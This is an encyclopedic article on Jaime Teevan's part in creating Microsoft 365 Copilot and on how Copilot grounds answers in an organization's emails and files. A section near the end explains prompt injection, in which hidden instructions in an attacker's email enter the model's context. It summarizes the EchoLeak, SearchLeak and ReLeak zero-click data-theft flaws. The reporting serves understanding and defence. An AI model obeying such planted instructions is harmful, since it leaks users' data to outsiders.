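# Jaime Teevan's role in the making of Microsoft 365 Copilot

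## Teevan's posts at Microsoft and the building of the first Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft announced in March 2023, is a paid AI assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and the company's other office products. A user types a request in ordinary language, and Copilot drafts a document, sums up a meeting or finds the spreadsheet figures needed to answer a question. The underlying technology came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

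Jaime Teevan, a computer scientist, has been a chief scientist at Microsoft since 2018. According to her official biographies, she led the creation of Copilot. She has also explained it in public more than most of her colleagues have. Much of what is known about the early work comes from her own talks and interviews, so it matters which parts other people confirm.

### Models, prompts and context

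Copilot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write. In November 2024, on Microsoft's podcast WorkLab, Teevan compared the training to a giant game of Mad Libs. The trainers hide a word, the model guesses it, and they reward a right guess or adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, after a wrong one. (In the GPT models behind Copilot, the hidden word is always the next one.) Teevan concluded that because the model continues the language it receives, a rude message tends to get a rude reply, and supplying two examples first helps in getting a good title.

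The prompt is the instruction a person gives. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the prompt, the conversation up to that point, which the software resends at every turn, and any documents, emails or meeting transcripts that the system adds. Adding such material is called grounding. Teevan told WorkLab that context matters at least as much as the model. She had come to the subject from work on search engines, where each new query brings an entirely new set of results.

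Teevan has worked both in Microsoft Research, the company's research division, and in the separate product groups that build and sell Windows, Office and other products.

### From the research division to the product side

Teevan spent her first eleven years at Microsoft in the research division. In February 2017 she was a principal researcher there and led a team on "microproductivity", the splitting of large jobs into pieces small enough for a spare minute, according to her personal statement for the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2017). Later that year she became technical advisor to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In Yale Scientific's profile *Jaime Teevan (TD ’98)*, she called the change "a transition to thinking about Microsoft the company." She said that as a researcher she had studied how organizations get work done without really understanding the question from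 the company's side.

The advisor post lasted about a year. In 2018 she became chief scientist for Experiences and Devices, the product division that then held Windows, Office, Teams, the Surface computers and the voice assistant Cortana. Later descriptions usually omit the division. WorkLab, for example, introduced her as Microsoft's first chief scientist. The full title is more informative because it places her in the organization that made Office. She also founded a research group there, the Office of Applied Research. On WorkLab, she described her job as driving "research-backed innovation in our core products". During the pandemic, it included coordinating the company's studies of hybrid work.

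Teevan had left the advisor post before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, so she cannot have helped steer Nadella towards OpenAI in that role. When OpenAI's newest models reached Office, she had been chief scientist for about four years. She told WorkLab that Nadella gave her the role "because he knew that a big disruption was coming", an explanation that needs some care because of the timing. He may well have said something like that in 2018, but it was a poor time for AI assistants. Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, describes the years around Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn as a time of disillusionment, after virtual assistants and chatbots had failed with consumers. It is easier in hindsight to see which disruption Nadella meant, and he may not have had a particular one in mind.

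### The GPT-4 meeting

Teevan was slow to be convinced by generative AI. MIT Sloan's *Want to make the most of generative AI?* reports her account from a keynote at a 2024 conference. She was still sceptical when she met Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to discuss GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. She placed the meeting about a year and a half before the talk, which suggests the later part of 2022.

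Teevan came prepared to find fault, and as a specialist in search and in how people use computers, she knew which questions to ask and how to break the model. She later remembered the back-and-forth, in which the model kept track of the context, handled ambiguous requests and dealt with conflicting constraints "in a really nuanced way". Office work depends on these abilities, though they sound modest beside passing an examination. A manager who asks for a shorter memo that still satisfies the lawyers is being ambiguous and setting conflicting constraints, and will probably change the request after seeing the first draft. On her short drive home, Teevan pulled over. "I sat there, and I screamed," she said, adding that she had not expected to see such a thing in her lifetime.

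Nobody else's account of that meeting has come to light, but the events around it are well documented. Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) dates the company's first access to early summer 2022, when a small group of senior leaders and responsible-AI experts began using technology similar to ChatGPT. In August, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman showed what would become GPT-4 at a dinner at Bill Gates's house. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described the evening in Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI*. Gates, Nadella, Guthrie and Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of Office and Windows, took turns trying to stump the model. It met Gates's challenge to pass the Advanced Placement biology test, an American school exam, but those present were more struck by its reply when he asked it to play a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a sick child's parents.

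Guthrie does not mention Teevan, and Teevan's account does not include a dinner, so she most likely attended a separate session. Nadella and Jha, who could commit the company and its Office division, had seen the technology by August at the latest. If Teevan's session came after the dinner, as her account of the timing suggests, then her change of mind did not start Microsoft's interest in GPT-4, but brought the scientist responsible for innovation in Office into an effort that her superiors already had reason to want.

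### The sprint

Teevan said the meeting began a sprint to bring language models to everyday workers. The sprint lasted well under a year. She told her audience at MIT that the model was only the start, and named what else the product needed.

Microsoft needed, among other things, the computing power to run the model continuously. It already had experience with training, the other large computing job. Under Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, it had built a supercomputer with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips on which OpenAI could train its models. But training a given model eventually ends, while an assistant inside Word uses computing time whenever somebody calls on it.

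Another was a secure way to feed in sensitive data and analyse it. A company's assistant is of little use unless it can read contracts, budgets and internal mail. At launch, Microsoft addressed this by keeping Copilot within each customer's existing access permissions.

Teevan's remaining requirement was that Copilot fit into the way people already work. She later used Excel as an example. To think about next quarter's budget, a user once had to open the program and plan a pivot table, a tool for regrouping rows of figures. With Copilot, the user can start by asking a question about the budget. People at Microsoft disagreed about which questions the first version should handle, and in which programs.

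Teevan told WorkLab that a small "V team", Microsoft slang for a virtual team drawn from different parts of the company, worked out the first features. Two teams had fairly different ideas of what Copilot should be. Each wrote a document describing its vision, and they had big discussions. The group then gave both documents to a language model and asked it what was similar, what was different and which questions were still unresolved. The differences turned out to be smaller than they had felt. The two sides agreed on the common ground, which left two disagreements for people to settle.

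The anecdote is useful but thin evidence about how Copilot was made. Teevan named neither the teams nor the two points they disputed, and she told the story two years later on a podcast from Microsoft, which employs her and sells Copilot. A language model asked to list similarities will produce some, so the exercise alone cannot show how deeply the teams disagreed. The general picture is supported by the Bloomberg reporters Austin Carr and Dina Bass, in a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. They reported that OpenAI demonstrated a new model to senior Microsoft executives in 2022, and that several groups in the company tried to adapt the technology to office work over the following months. One promising prototype, "intelligent recap", summarized conference calls in Teams. Groups working in parallel would naturally arrive at rival designs, and Teevan's story describes how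 two of them were reconciled.

### The launch of March 2023

Microsoft presented Copilot in a livestream on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Nadella said that people had been using AI "on autopilot" for years, in search engines and autocorrect, and would now use it as a copilot. In the demonstrations, Copilot made a slide deck, picked out data in Excel and summarized a Teams meeting and its follow-up tasks. Another feature, Business Chat, could take a request such as "Tell my team how we updated the product strategy" and write a status update from the morning's meetings, emails and chats.

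Jared Spataro, the corporate vice president for Modern Work and Business Applications, said that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". Sumit Chauhan, who headed the Office product group, warned viewers not to send a generated marketing document to a customer without reviewing it first. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Powered Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Off Impressive Capabilities* (2023) noted that the user corrected or restyled Copilot's output in many of the demonstrations.

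Teevan spoke about responsible use at the presentation. The Verge's *Microsoft announces Copilot* (2023) gives the fullest version of her remarks. She said that Microsoft had "mitigations in place" for cases where the system got things wrong, showed bias or was misused, and that it was also working on long-term implications and new risks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its own restrictions. She said that every Copilot feature had passed privacy checks and was under real-time monitoring. She also admitted, "We're going to make mistakes, but when we do, we'll address them quickly," a line that several outlets picked up. Newsio reported her explanation that only 20 corporate customers would test the product at first, so that Microsoft could learn how it behaved in real use.

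This was candid for a product launch, but outsiders could check little of it. Teevan gave no error rates and, as Redmond Channel Partner observed, did not describe the mitigations in much detail. The privacy checks she cited did not address the danger that Spataro and Chauhan had raised, since a summary can comply with every access rule and still be false. Others were more specific. Jon Friedman, the head of design and research, said that Copilot's answers cited sources and that users could report mistakes. Spataro wrote in a blog post that researchers, engineers and policy experts reviewed the company's AI systems for potential harms, filtered harmful content and blocked some sensitive topics. The same month, Microsoft made significant cuts to one of its AI ethics teams.

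Everyone on the stage assumed that users would catch what the safeguards missed. Critics doubted this. Newsio's report mentions Noah Giansiracusa and Gary Marcus, two technologists who had warned that people may trust tools like ChatGPT too much and take their advice to heart. Neither side claimed that the model was reliable. They disagreed about whether busy people would check its work, and a staged demonstration could not settle that. The small first trial was the most concrete safeguard Teevan offered, because it limited the damage while Microsoft found out whether users would check.

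In an article Microsoft published for the launch, Teevan said that AI helped her think more critically about her work and was "truly augmenting the way that I think". On 26 April, Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who then sat on Microsoft's board, and Aria Finger released an interview with her on their podcast, Possible. The running order of the episode, *Jaime Teevan on the future of work* (2023), has no item on Copilot itself. The conversation opens with more than seven minutes on microproductivity and how AI was changing it, then turns to hybrid work, language-model "clones" of workers, stress, the four-day week and how to measure joy alongside productivity. It spends just under three minutes on whether AI will take people's jobs. Six weeks after the launch, Teevan was discussing the new technology mainly as a development in her long-standing subject, how people spend their working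 time.

### Who made Copilot

Claims about Teevan's role vary in strength. MIT Technology Review wrote in a 2026 speaker biography that she "led the creation of M365 Copilot". *Jaime Teevan*, from the photo agency Shutterstock, uses the word "spearheaded". Both are official biographies, which the subject or her office normally supplies, and Teevan sits on Shutterstock's board. Hazenbush made a narrower claim in 2023, when Time magazine named Teevan one of the hundred most influential people in AI. He wrote in *Time100 AI List Features CRA Board Member Jaime Teevan* that she had spent the past year leading the integration of GPT-4 into Word, Excel, Outlook and other core products. He too wrote for an organization whose board she served on, but he did so while the work was under way, and his dates fit her own account. Microsoft has described her role more mildly, saying she is responsible for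 research-backed innovation in its core products, "including M365 Copilot".

The "creation" of Copilot included much work by other people. Scott did the most to obtain the technology. He led Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, and Altman has said that Scott sold him on the deal. Charles Duhigg's New Yorker article on the two companies (copy on Readwise) describes Scott as the person most responsible for their partnership. That partnership gave Teevan access to GPT-4 for testing.

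Jha ran the division responsible for Copilot, Office and Windows, and had tried the model at Gates's table. Chauhan headed the product group for the Office programs that the model had to be built into. Spataro presented Copilot to business customers and published the fullest explanation of it on the day. He and Chauhan also gave viewers the plainest advice on what to do about its errors. Teevan was less familiar to the press, and Quartz mistakenly called her Microsoft's chief data scientist.

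That leaves Teevan the stage between a working model and a defined product, when someone had to decide what a language model should do inside Word or Teams. Hazenbush's description fits that work, as does her story of the rival documents, which places her in the small group that chose the first features. The claim that she "led the early integration" is therefore well supported, though mostly by sources close to her, while "led the creation" is fair only if creation means that stage. Even then, she worked in an organization that Jha ran, alongside product teams with their own designs, and no published account from Jha, Chauhan or Spataro describes how they divided the decisions with her.

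The management above her has since changed. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that Jha would retire and step down on 1 July, according to SAMexpert. *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky to depart* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Roslansky, who oversees both Office and LinkedIn, is also leaving. Teevan's title in the 2026 biography is still Chief Scientist and Technical Fellow, as it was on the day of the launch.

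## How Copilot draws on an organization's own data

Teevan said on Microsoft's podcast WorkLab in November 2024 that context matters at least as much as the model. She had already raised this theme the year before in *From Documents to Dialogues* (Teevan, 2023), her slides for the data-mining conference KDD. They listed "Grounded in Your Data" as one of four marks of "Enterprise Grade AI", along with global scale, trustworthiness and a place in existing workflows.

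Teevan is plainly right about many office questions. A model can't learn from its training that a meeting has moved to Wednesday, for example. But making a pasted paragraph more polite requires little information beyond the paragraph itself, so the result depends mostly on the quality of the model.

The claim also suits Microsoft, which relies on other firms for Copilot's leading models but holds customers' emails, files and calendars in its own services. By March 2026, chat users could choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Patton wrote in *A closer look at Work IQ* (2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog. Dodd Willingham, a product manager in Microsoft's IT organization, offers some support for Teevan's view. In Microsoft's account of its own use of Copilot, he recalls a period when nobody was adding new content, yet measures of quality and user satisfaction kept rising.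 He credits better handling of context, but he gives no figures and does not say whether the models stayed the same, so better models could also explain the rise.

### Two meanings of grounding

Teevan used the word "grounding" in two senses on WorkLab. In the study of conversation, it means the back-and-forth through which people reach a shared understanding, as when someone asks whether the report is ready and a colleague replies, "The quarterly one?" Teevan said that this makes up a large part of any conversation. In the technical sense, grounding means adding documents and similar material to a model's context. She said that people in her field use the word for documents "just the same way" as for talk between humans.

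The analogy with conversation is loose, because two people talking check on each other, and either can notice a misunderstanding and repair it. Copilot puts a document into the model's input, and if it is the wrong document, the model will often write just as fluently from it. The user can make a similar repair by replying "No, use Friday's version", but only after spotting the mistake.

Teevan drew her broadest conclusion from the technical sense of "grounding", arguing that "the entire data estate of an organization" becomes grounding material. Besides informing the colleagues who read it, a planning memo or meeting transcript can now supply part of an answer months later for someone who never knew it existed. Teevan presented this as an opportunity for people to reason together over their organization's knowledge. She did not discuss the superseded budgets, abandoned plans and multiple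 versions of the same slide deck that a company's files also include.

### One morning question, step by step

Teevan told WorkLab that she starts every morning by asking Copilot, "what's top of mind for me right now?" It goes through her emails, meetings and conversations and names five things she has been thinking about. She finds this calming when she has "27 thoughts running in 27 directions". She did not explain how Copilot arrives at the five, so the steps below come from Microsoft's documentation, and the details of her week used to illustrate them are invented.

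Suppose it is Tuesday, and that on Monday Teevan exchanged a dozen emails about the budget for summer interns and attended a recorded planning meeting, where the group moved a product review from Friday to Wednesday. A Word document on the team's site in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, still gives Friday as the date. Late Monday night, a colleague added a new document with the right date to the same site.

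Teevan types her question, and the app sends it to Copilot, a layer of software between the app and the language model. Before sending anything to the model, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which software reads a customer's emails, files, meetings and contacts. It also searches the semantic index, which, according to Microsoft's technical documentation, adds search by meaning to the older keyword search.

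A keyword search finds the exact words of a query, and Graph then ranks the results using its data about the user and her close colleagues. The semantic index represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors close together, so the software can search for the stored vectors nearest to the query's. In Microsoft's example, a user is looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also includes words such as "elated", "excited" and "amazed", so it can find the email even if the word "praise" isn't in it.

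The index has an organization-wide part, built from text-based SharePoint files, and a part for each user, which covers that person's mailbox and documents. One paragraph of Microsoft's page describes the personal part as still to come, but the page's table of supported content lists it as available. The supported content includes Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files but not Excel workbooks, although Patton counts workbooks among the data that Copilot can draw on.

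Teevan's question is hard for either kind of search because it names no subject. The text closest in meaning to "top of mind" may be an email that just happens to use the phrase. Useful results therefore have to come largely from other clues, such as dates, calendar entries and the people she has been writing to. Graph stores these records of activity and collaboration. In the example, these clues would probably bring up the intern emails, the transcript of the planning meeting, the calendar entry for the review and the old Word document.

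Copilot applies Teevan's access rights to this search, so it leaves out a colleague's private notes on the review, even if they would be the best source. Microsoft uses the same access controls here as in its other office services.

Copilot then combines her question with the retrieved passages about interns and a product review, adds any standing instructions she has given, and sends this longer prompt to the model. Teevan said that Copilot will "comb through" her emails and meetings, which fairly describes the search, but the model receives only what the search has selected, not her whole mailbox. Patton calls this selection "a bounded set of relevant candidates".

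Microsoft's training material for administrators describes the steps after the model writes its five items. Copilot may go back to Graph for more grounding, and it runs responsible-AI checks and reviews for security, compliance and privacy. It also generates any commands the app must carry out. It then returns the answer to the app, with citations that Teevan can open.

Copilot could get the date of the review wrong. New documents on a shared site enter the index once a day, so the one her colleague added on Monday night may not be there on Tuesday morning. Changes to a document already in the index take effect immediately, so Copilot would have had the right date if the colleague had corrected the old file instead. As it is, the transcript gives Wednesday and the old document gives Friday, and the model has to select one. If nobody had recorded the meeting, Friday might be the only date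 it received. Copilot could then tell Teevan to prepare for Friday and cite a genuine file that she has permission to read. Microsoft's list of checks does not include whether a date is still correct.

A missing source is harder to notice than an outdated one. The semantic index does not cover shared mailboxes or archived mail. If the discussion of the interns had taken place in a shared mailbox, Copilot might have left the subject out of its five items and included something less important instead. The list would still be well phrased and look complete, and checking the citations would not expose the omission, since they lead only to what Copilot found.

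Microsoft's help page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* acknowledges part of the problem. It warns that Copilot may answer in general terms when it finds no relevant source, and may give an outdated answer when a user points it to an old file. It advises users to link the latest version, ask Copilot to confirm the publication date, and review the sources before acting. This is good advice for someone who knows which file she needs, but Teevan asks her morning question because she has not yet sorted out what matters.

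### Work IQ

Microsoft has added to this system since Teevan described her routine. It introduced Work IQ at its 2025 Ignite conference, according to Infused Innovations' *Work IQ, Fabric IQ, and Foundry IQ*. Microsoft calls Work IQ an "intelligence layer", and Patton divides its parts into data, context, and skills and tools.

Copilot can now draw on more than office files. In March 2026, Microsoft was adding records from Dynamics 365, its software for sales and customer service, so that Copilot could connect a supplier's complaint in a Teams call with its likely effect on stock and sales. Customers can also bring in data from other companies' systems through connectors. Most connectors copy the data into Graph and index it. A newer kind, which Microsoft offers as an early preview, reads the outside system live instead, which should avoid indexing delays.

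The context layer includes the semantic index and a memory. The memory stores what a user tells Copilot to remember, such as a style she dislikes, and what Copilot infers from her past chats. The skills are written instructions for particular jobs, such as scheduling a meeting or finding an obscure old document, and the tools are the software that carries them out.

Aisha Hasan, another product manager in the IT organization, said in Microsoft's account that Work IQ is "not really a brand-new capability" but an evolution of the access to company data that users already had. Copilot's memory could make the most difference to Teevan's morning question. If Copilot has a record of her role and current projects, which the question does not mention, it can use that record to rank Monday's emails. But a remembered project may have ended, and a wrong inference in Copilot's memory could do the same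 damage as the old Word document and would be harder to trace.

Work IQ also cannot make up for records that do not exist. Microsoft's IT staff tell other companies that it can use only data that are available and not deliberately hidden. They set up their own meetings with AI in mind and often record them.

Users see little of this beyond a single Work IQ button, which has replaced the Work and Web tabs in Copilot's chat and is on by default for people with a paid licence. With the button off, Copilot can still use the web and any attached files but not the user's work data, so it would have almost nothing to draw on in answering Teevan's question.

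Microsoft (2026) announced that from 16 June 2026, developers could connect their own agents to Work IQ and pay by use, even if the customer had no Copilot licences. The company was now selling context separately from its own assistant, which fits Teevan's 2024 argument but is not evidence of her influence. Neither Patton's post nor the IT organization's account mentions her.

### Files that too many people can open

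The permission check enforces only the permissions that people have set. Suppose a manager saved a document about salaries on a site open to all staff, and for years nobody found it because nobody knew its name or thought to look. An employee who asks Copilot an innocent question about pay might get an answer based on that document. Copilot would have followed the access rules, but the file would no longer be protected by being hard to find.

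Microsoft acknowledges this in the account of its own use, where it writes that Work IQ "exposes weaknesses where governance is inconsistent". Administrators can keep a sensitive site out of the semantic index only by removing it from search altogether, so employees lose the ordinary search results too. They can also classify files with sensitivity labels, which can add encryption. Microsoft also provides Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits Copilot and company-wide search to a chosen set of sites while the customer corrects its permissions. A link that works for everyone in the company can expose a file less than it seems to, because the file enters only the personal indexes of people who open the link, not the organization-wide index.

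All these remedies make Copilot safer by limiting the data it can use. An organization that wants to ground Copilot in all its data, as Teevan proposed, first has to decide who should be able to read what, and few companies have ever needed to do that thoroughly.

Labels can also fail, as they did in a bug that came to light on 21 January 2026. Copilot Chat could summarize emails marked confidential, although the customers' policies told it to skip them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the bug affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said that it had deployed a fix worldwide, and that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is a reasonable defence, since the emails were the user's own, but the bug still defeated a separate protection that customers had set up to keep the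 text from the AI whoever was asking.

### Hostile text in the mailbox

Outsiders can also add to an organization's data, most easily by sending an email. Since the model receives the user's question and the retrieved material together as text, an instruction hidden in an email may influence the model as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Teevan had named jailbreaks as a new risk at Copilot's launch, but in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the rules, while prompt injection is an attack on the user. The permission check offers little protection, because the email is in the user's mailbox and Copilot searches with the user's rights.

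The first well-known case came in June 2025, when the start-up Aim Security revealed a flaw named EchoLeak. Fortune (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that an attacker could reach sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no attacker had obtained customers' data, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. A year later, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another weakness that could have allowed data theft after a single click.

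On 3 December 2026, the security company Cato Networks published three more zero-click attack routes. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In these attacks, the attacker's email sits unopened in the inbox until the user asks Copilot something legitimate and Copilot's search retrieves the email. Microsoft had closed the routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

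Aim and Cato both sell protection for AI systems, so they have an interest in publicizing such flaws. Still, Microsoft did have to fix them, and new zero-click routes turned up well over a year after it had dealt with EchoLeak. This suggests that its repairs have blocked particular routes but left the underlying weakness, which is that the model processes trusted and untrusted text together. Asking a broad question about recent email every morning gives a hostile message more chances to enter the context than asking about one named file.

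## How research reached the product

Nearly twenty years before Teevan told WorkLab about her morning question to Copilot, she helped design software that searched people's own email and documents to work out what they wanted. It is harder to tell how much of that research, or her colleagues', reached Copilot.

When WorkLab host Molly Wood asked how research was driving the work on AI, Teevan named three areas. Researchers build models and fine-tune them, training finished models further for particular uses. They work on orchestration, the software around the model that determines what to retrieve, what to send and what to do with the reply. They also study how AI affects people and organizations.

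OpenAI had built the model for the first Copilot, so Microsoft's researchers had more to add in the other two areas. But hardly anyone had yet studied how people work with such models. In April 2026, Teevan hosted an episode of *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast, in which she, Butler and colleagues looked back on that time. Jake Hofman, a researcher at the company's New York lab, recalled that in January 2023 people were mostly testing models in isolation. Few had both access to a model and a way to run experiments with human users. Microsoft announced Copilot two months later, so whatever Teevan brought to it from research on people must have come mostly from older work on search, attention and how to split up tasks.

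### Researchers in the product division

Teevan founded the Office of Applied Research on the product side of Microsoft. According to its public page, Microsoft Research's *Office of Applied Research* (March 2020), the group does research for Microsoft's core products, supports applied researchers elsewhere in the company, and connects product groups with Microsoft Research and university labs. The group aims for products to improve as people do, by trying something quickly, making mistakes and collecting feedback.

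In January 2026 the page listed twelve members, including Teevan. A dozen people can build only a tiny part of Office, so most of the group's influence presumably comes through the product teams it works with. Members also publish academic research. Four of them, Teevan, Brent Hecht, Mengting Wan and Longqi Yang, shared a best paper award at the KDD conference in 2022, according to Microsoft's *News & features*. The award is evidence of their academic standing but doesn't show that their work contributed to Copilot.

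Microsoft had tried similar arrangements before. In 2007, it announced an applied research group for search and advertising, which Rick Rashid, then its head of research, called a new model for moving technologies quickly into products (Microsoft, 2007). Nadella, then a vice president in search and advertising, credited earlier collaboration with researchers for advances in search relevance and spam prevention. He therefore already knew the idea when he made Teevan chief scientist in 2018.

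People in such groups can be unsure of their role. A member of PROSE, a team in another product organization, wrote in a Microsoft post about asking colleagues in 2015 whether they were former researchers building products or a research team embedded among engineers. The writer had thought the answer was obvious and was surprised by the replies.

Today the link between research and Copilot is most explicit in a set of groups called M365 Research. Microsoft says one of them develops agents so that Copilot can become "a trusted and skilled digital coworker", while another works on the reliability and efficiency of the company's services. These descriptions cover the groups' aims, but not which of their results customers are already using.

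### The New Future of Work reports

Another route began with an internal web page. In the spring of 2020, after Microsoft sent its staff home, Teevan and Hecht received many emails from executives and engineers with questions about remote work. Over a weekend they put up a page listing existing research and the groups working on each topic. Hecht recalled in Microsoft Research's *New Future of Work* (2021), a podcast in which Teevan interviewed him, that within a week or two the page had turned into a company-wide initiative, which grew to 50 projects. The contributors came from Office, Xbox, LinkedIn, human resources and the department that manages Microsoft's buildings.

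Teevan said on the podcast that she had been scared. She expected a downturn and thought the company might decide it could do without research. Hecht wrote a page or two summarizing studies of earlier downturns, which suggested that companies that invested in research recovered faster.

The initiative's members agreed to share findings with one another, inform the public and Microsoft's leaders, shape the company's working practices, and get results to product leaders as soon as they needed them. Hecht acknowledged that not everything had worked. He said that teams in large companies like to discover things for themselves and talk directly to customers, often without first reading what others have published. He also thought that Microsoft did not yet take social science seriously enough.

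The reports have appeared every year since 2021, usually in December. The 2025 edition has more than 50 authors and draws on outside studies as well as Microsoft's own. Jenna Butler, one of its editors, said on *Ideas* that the team includes a claim only when it has a researcher in that area and feels confident in the data. When Teevan reread the introductions, she found that she had written in 2021 that work would never be the same, in 2022 that it was changing faster than it had in a generation, and in 2023 that it had been through two generational shifts. She now thinks these were all part of one long change in how digital technology supports work.

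Hecht's clearest example of research affecting a product was Viva, Microsoft's software for employee well-being and internal communication. He called it a research-driven expansion of what the company counted as productivity software. The claim for Copilot is less specific. If the 2023 report came out in December as usual, it appeared nine months after Copilot's launch. Butler describes the reports as summaries for a broad readership. Nobody on either podcast named a Copilot feature that came from one, though product teams may well read them.

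### Building before the need is known

In her LinkedIn article "Creating a Science-Forward Organization", Teevan wrote that AI puts scientific innovation "at the heart of digital product development". She thinks it no longer makes sense to follow the traditional approach of starting with a known user need and then building deterministic features to meet it, because the technology is advancing so quickly.

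A deterministic feature, such as the sort button in Excel, always gives the same result for the same input, and engineers can specify exactly what it must do and test whether it does it. Language models are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output, and nobody can write down the right reply to every request someone might make of Copilot. The team therefore has to try the model out, watch what people do with it and adjust, which makes product development look much more like research.

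Teevan's case against fixed features is strong, but she overstates her case against known needs. People who join a meeting late have always wanted to know what they missed, and call summaries were among the prototypes that came before Copilot. Some parts of an AI product must also stay deterministic, such as permission checks, because no customer would accept one that was only usually right.

### Personalized search

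The best evidence that Teevan's research could change a Microsoft product comes from Bing. The work began when she was a doctoral student at MIT, and the original method was rather different from the one that Bing shipped.

*Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis of Interests and Activities* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2005) uses the query "IR" as an example. A web search for it returned stock quotes for Ingersoll-Rand, pages from Iran (whose web addresses end in .ir) and material on infrared light, but only a few pages on information retrieval, the science of search. The researchers wanted to put the right kind of page first without making anyone type more. Their software reordered the search engine's top results using an index of everything the person had created, copied or viewed, including web pages, emails, calendar items and documents. It ran on the person's own computer, partly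 to protect privacy.

The software gives each word a weight:

w = log [ (r + 0.5)(N − n + 0.5) / ((n + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5)) ]

The collection that represents the web has N documents, n of which contain the word. The person has R documents, r of which contain the word. The fraction compares the odds of finding the word in one of the person's documents with the odds of finding it in a document from the web. Adding 0.5 keeps the formula usable when a count is zero. Words more common in the person's documents than on the web get a positive weight, and words less common there get a negative one. To score a search result, the software multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word appears in the result, then adds up the products.

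The best version used the titles and short extracts of the search results to represent the web, and counted only personal files that matched the query. Suppose a search for "IR" returns 50 results, and an information-retrieval researcher and a chemist each have 200 files that mention the term. The weights below use invented counts and natural logarithms.

| Word | Results with the word (n, of 50) | Researcher's files (r, of 200) | Researcher's weight | Chemist's files (r, of 200) | Chemist's weight |
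|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrieval | 5 | 120 | +2.52 | 4 | −1.66 |
| infrared | 15 | 4 | −2.95 | 120 | +1.23 |

Suppose a researcher and a chemist both type "IR", and two results differ only in that one contains "retrieval" and the other "infrared". The researcher sees the page on retrieval first, while the chemist sees the one on infrared light first.

To test the method, fifteen Microsoft employees each rated the top 50 results, shown in random order, for about ten queries. The researchers then scored each ranking from 0, the worst possible order given those ratings, to 1, the best. Over 131 queries, the personal ranking averaged 0.46. The search engine's ordinary ranking, which could also use information such as the links between pages, averaged 0.56. Merging the two raised the average to 0.58, a small but statistically significant gain.

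Among the kinds of personal data tested, a person's whole index worked better than recent items alone or web pages alone, and a list of past queries worked worst. Results improved with more knowledge of the person, which is close to what Teevan later said about context.

Bing adopted something much simpler. Teevan told Yale Scientific that in her doctoral thesis she had found that more than a third of search queries are repeats. People use search engines to return to pages they already know. One person may type "lottery" to reach the Michigan lottery and another to reach the one in Illinois, as the blogger glinden (2011) noted in *Personal navigation and re-finding*. In *Understanding and Predicting Personal Navigation*, Teevan, Liebling and Geetha (2011) showed that for one sixth of all web queries, software could use such habits to predict with very high accuracy which result a person would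 click.

They presented the paper the same week Bing announced a feature built on the same idea. *Making search yours* (Bing, 2011) gives the example of "acs", which can mean the American Chemical Society or the American Cancer Society. If a chemist keeps choosing the first, Bing moves it to the top of that user's results. Kolakowski (2011) described the feature in the same way in *Microsoft's Bing Testing Personalized Search Experience*. A Microsoft patent on the method, *Personalized navigation using a search engine* (Dumais, Geetha and colleagues, 2014), lists Teevan as one of four inventors.

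The route into Bing is well documented, since a paper, a product announcement and a patent all describe the same mechanism. The size of the benefit is less certain. The CV that Teevan gave the CRA mentions a "significant improvement to core ranking performance metrics" but gives no figures.

Bing used the simpler idea, even though moving up results from sites that a person had visited before made no significant difference in the 2005 test. Bing's rule was narrower, applying only when the same person repeated the same query. It also needed only the queries and clicks that Bing could record on its own servers, whereas the richer method needed an index of everyone's private files.

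Copilot uses the kind of personal data that Bing did without. Copilot closely resembles the 2005 software, but that does not show that its engineers worked from the paper. One difference is that when the 2005 software ranked results badly, the right link was still a few lines further down the page, whereas an error in Copilot's choice of document goes into its answer.

### Microproductivity and attention

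Teevan's work on search led her to microproductivity. She told Yale Scientific that more than half of all queries belong to longer sessions, such as planning a holiday in Hawaii over several days, but that search engines prioritize speed above all else. She began to study "slow search", or what a search engine could do with more time. Slow search looks at how small queries add up to a large task, while microproductivity starts with the large task and breaks it into smaller ones.

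Much of this research was about writing. Her CRA file includes papers on splitting collaborative writing into microtasks, writing from a smartwatch with help from online crowd workers, and giving such workers enough context for a complex piece. In 2018, according to the bibliography dblp, she and her colleagues published a paper on Play Write, a mobile tool for writing in small pieces, and another on using conversational software to help people detach from work and return to it.

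Teevan's CV says that she "introduced microproductivity into Office applications", and her biography at the University of Washington Information School repeats the claim. Neither names a feature that would support it.

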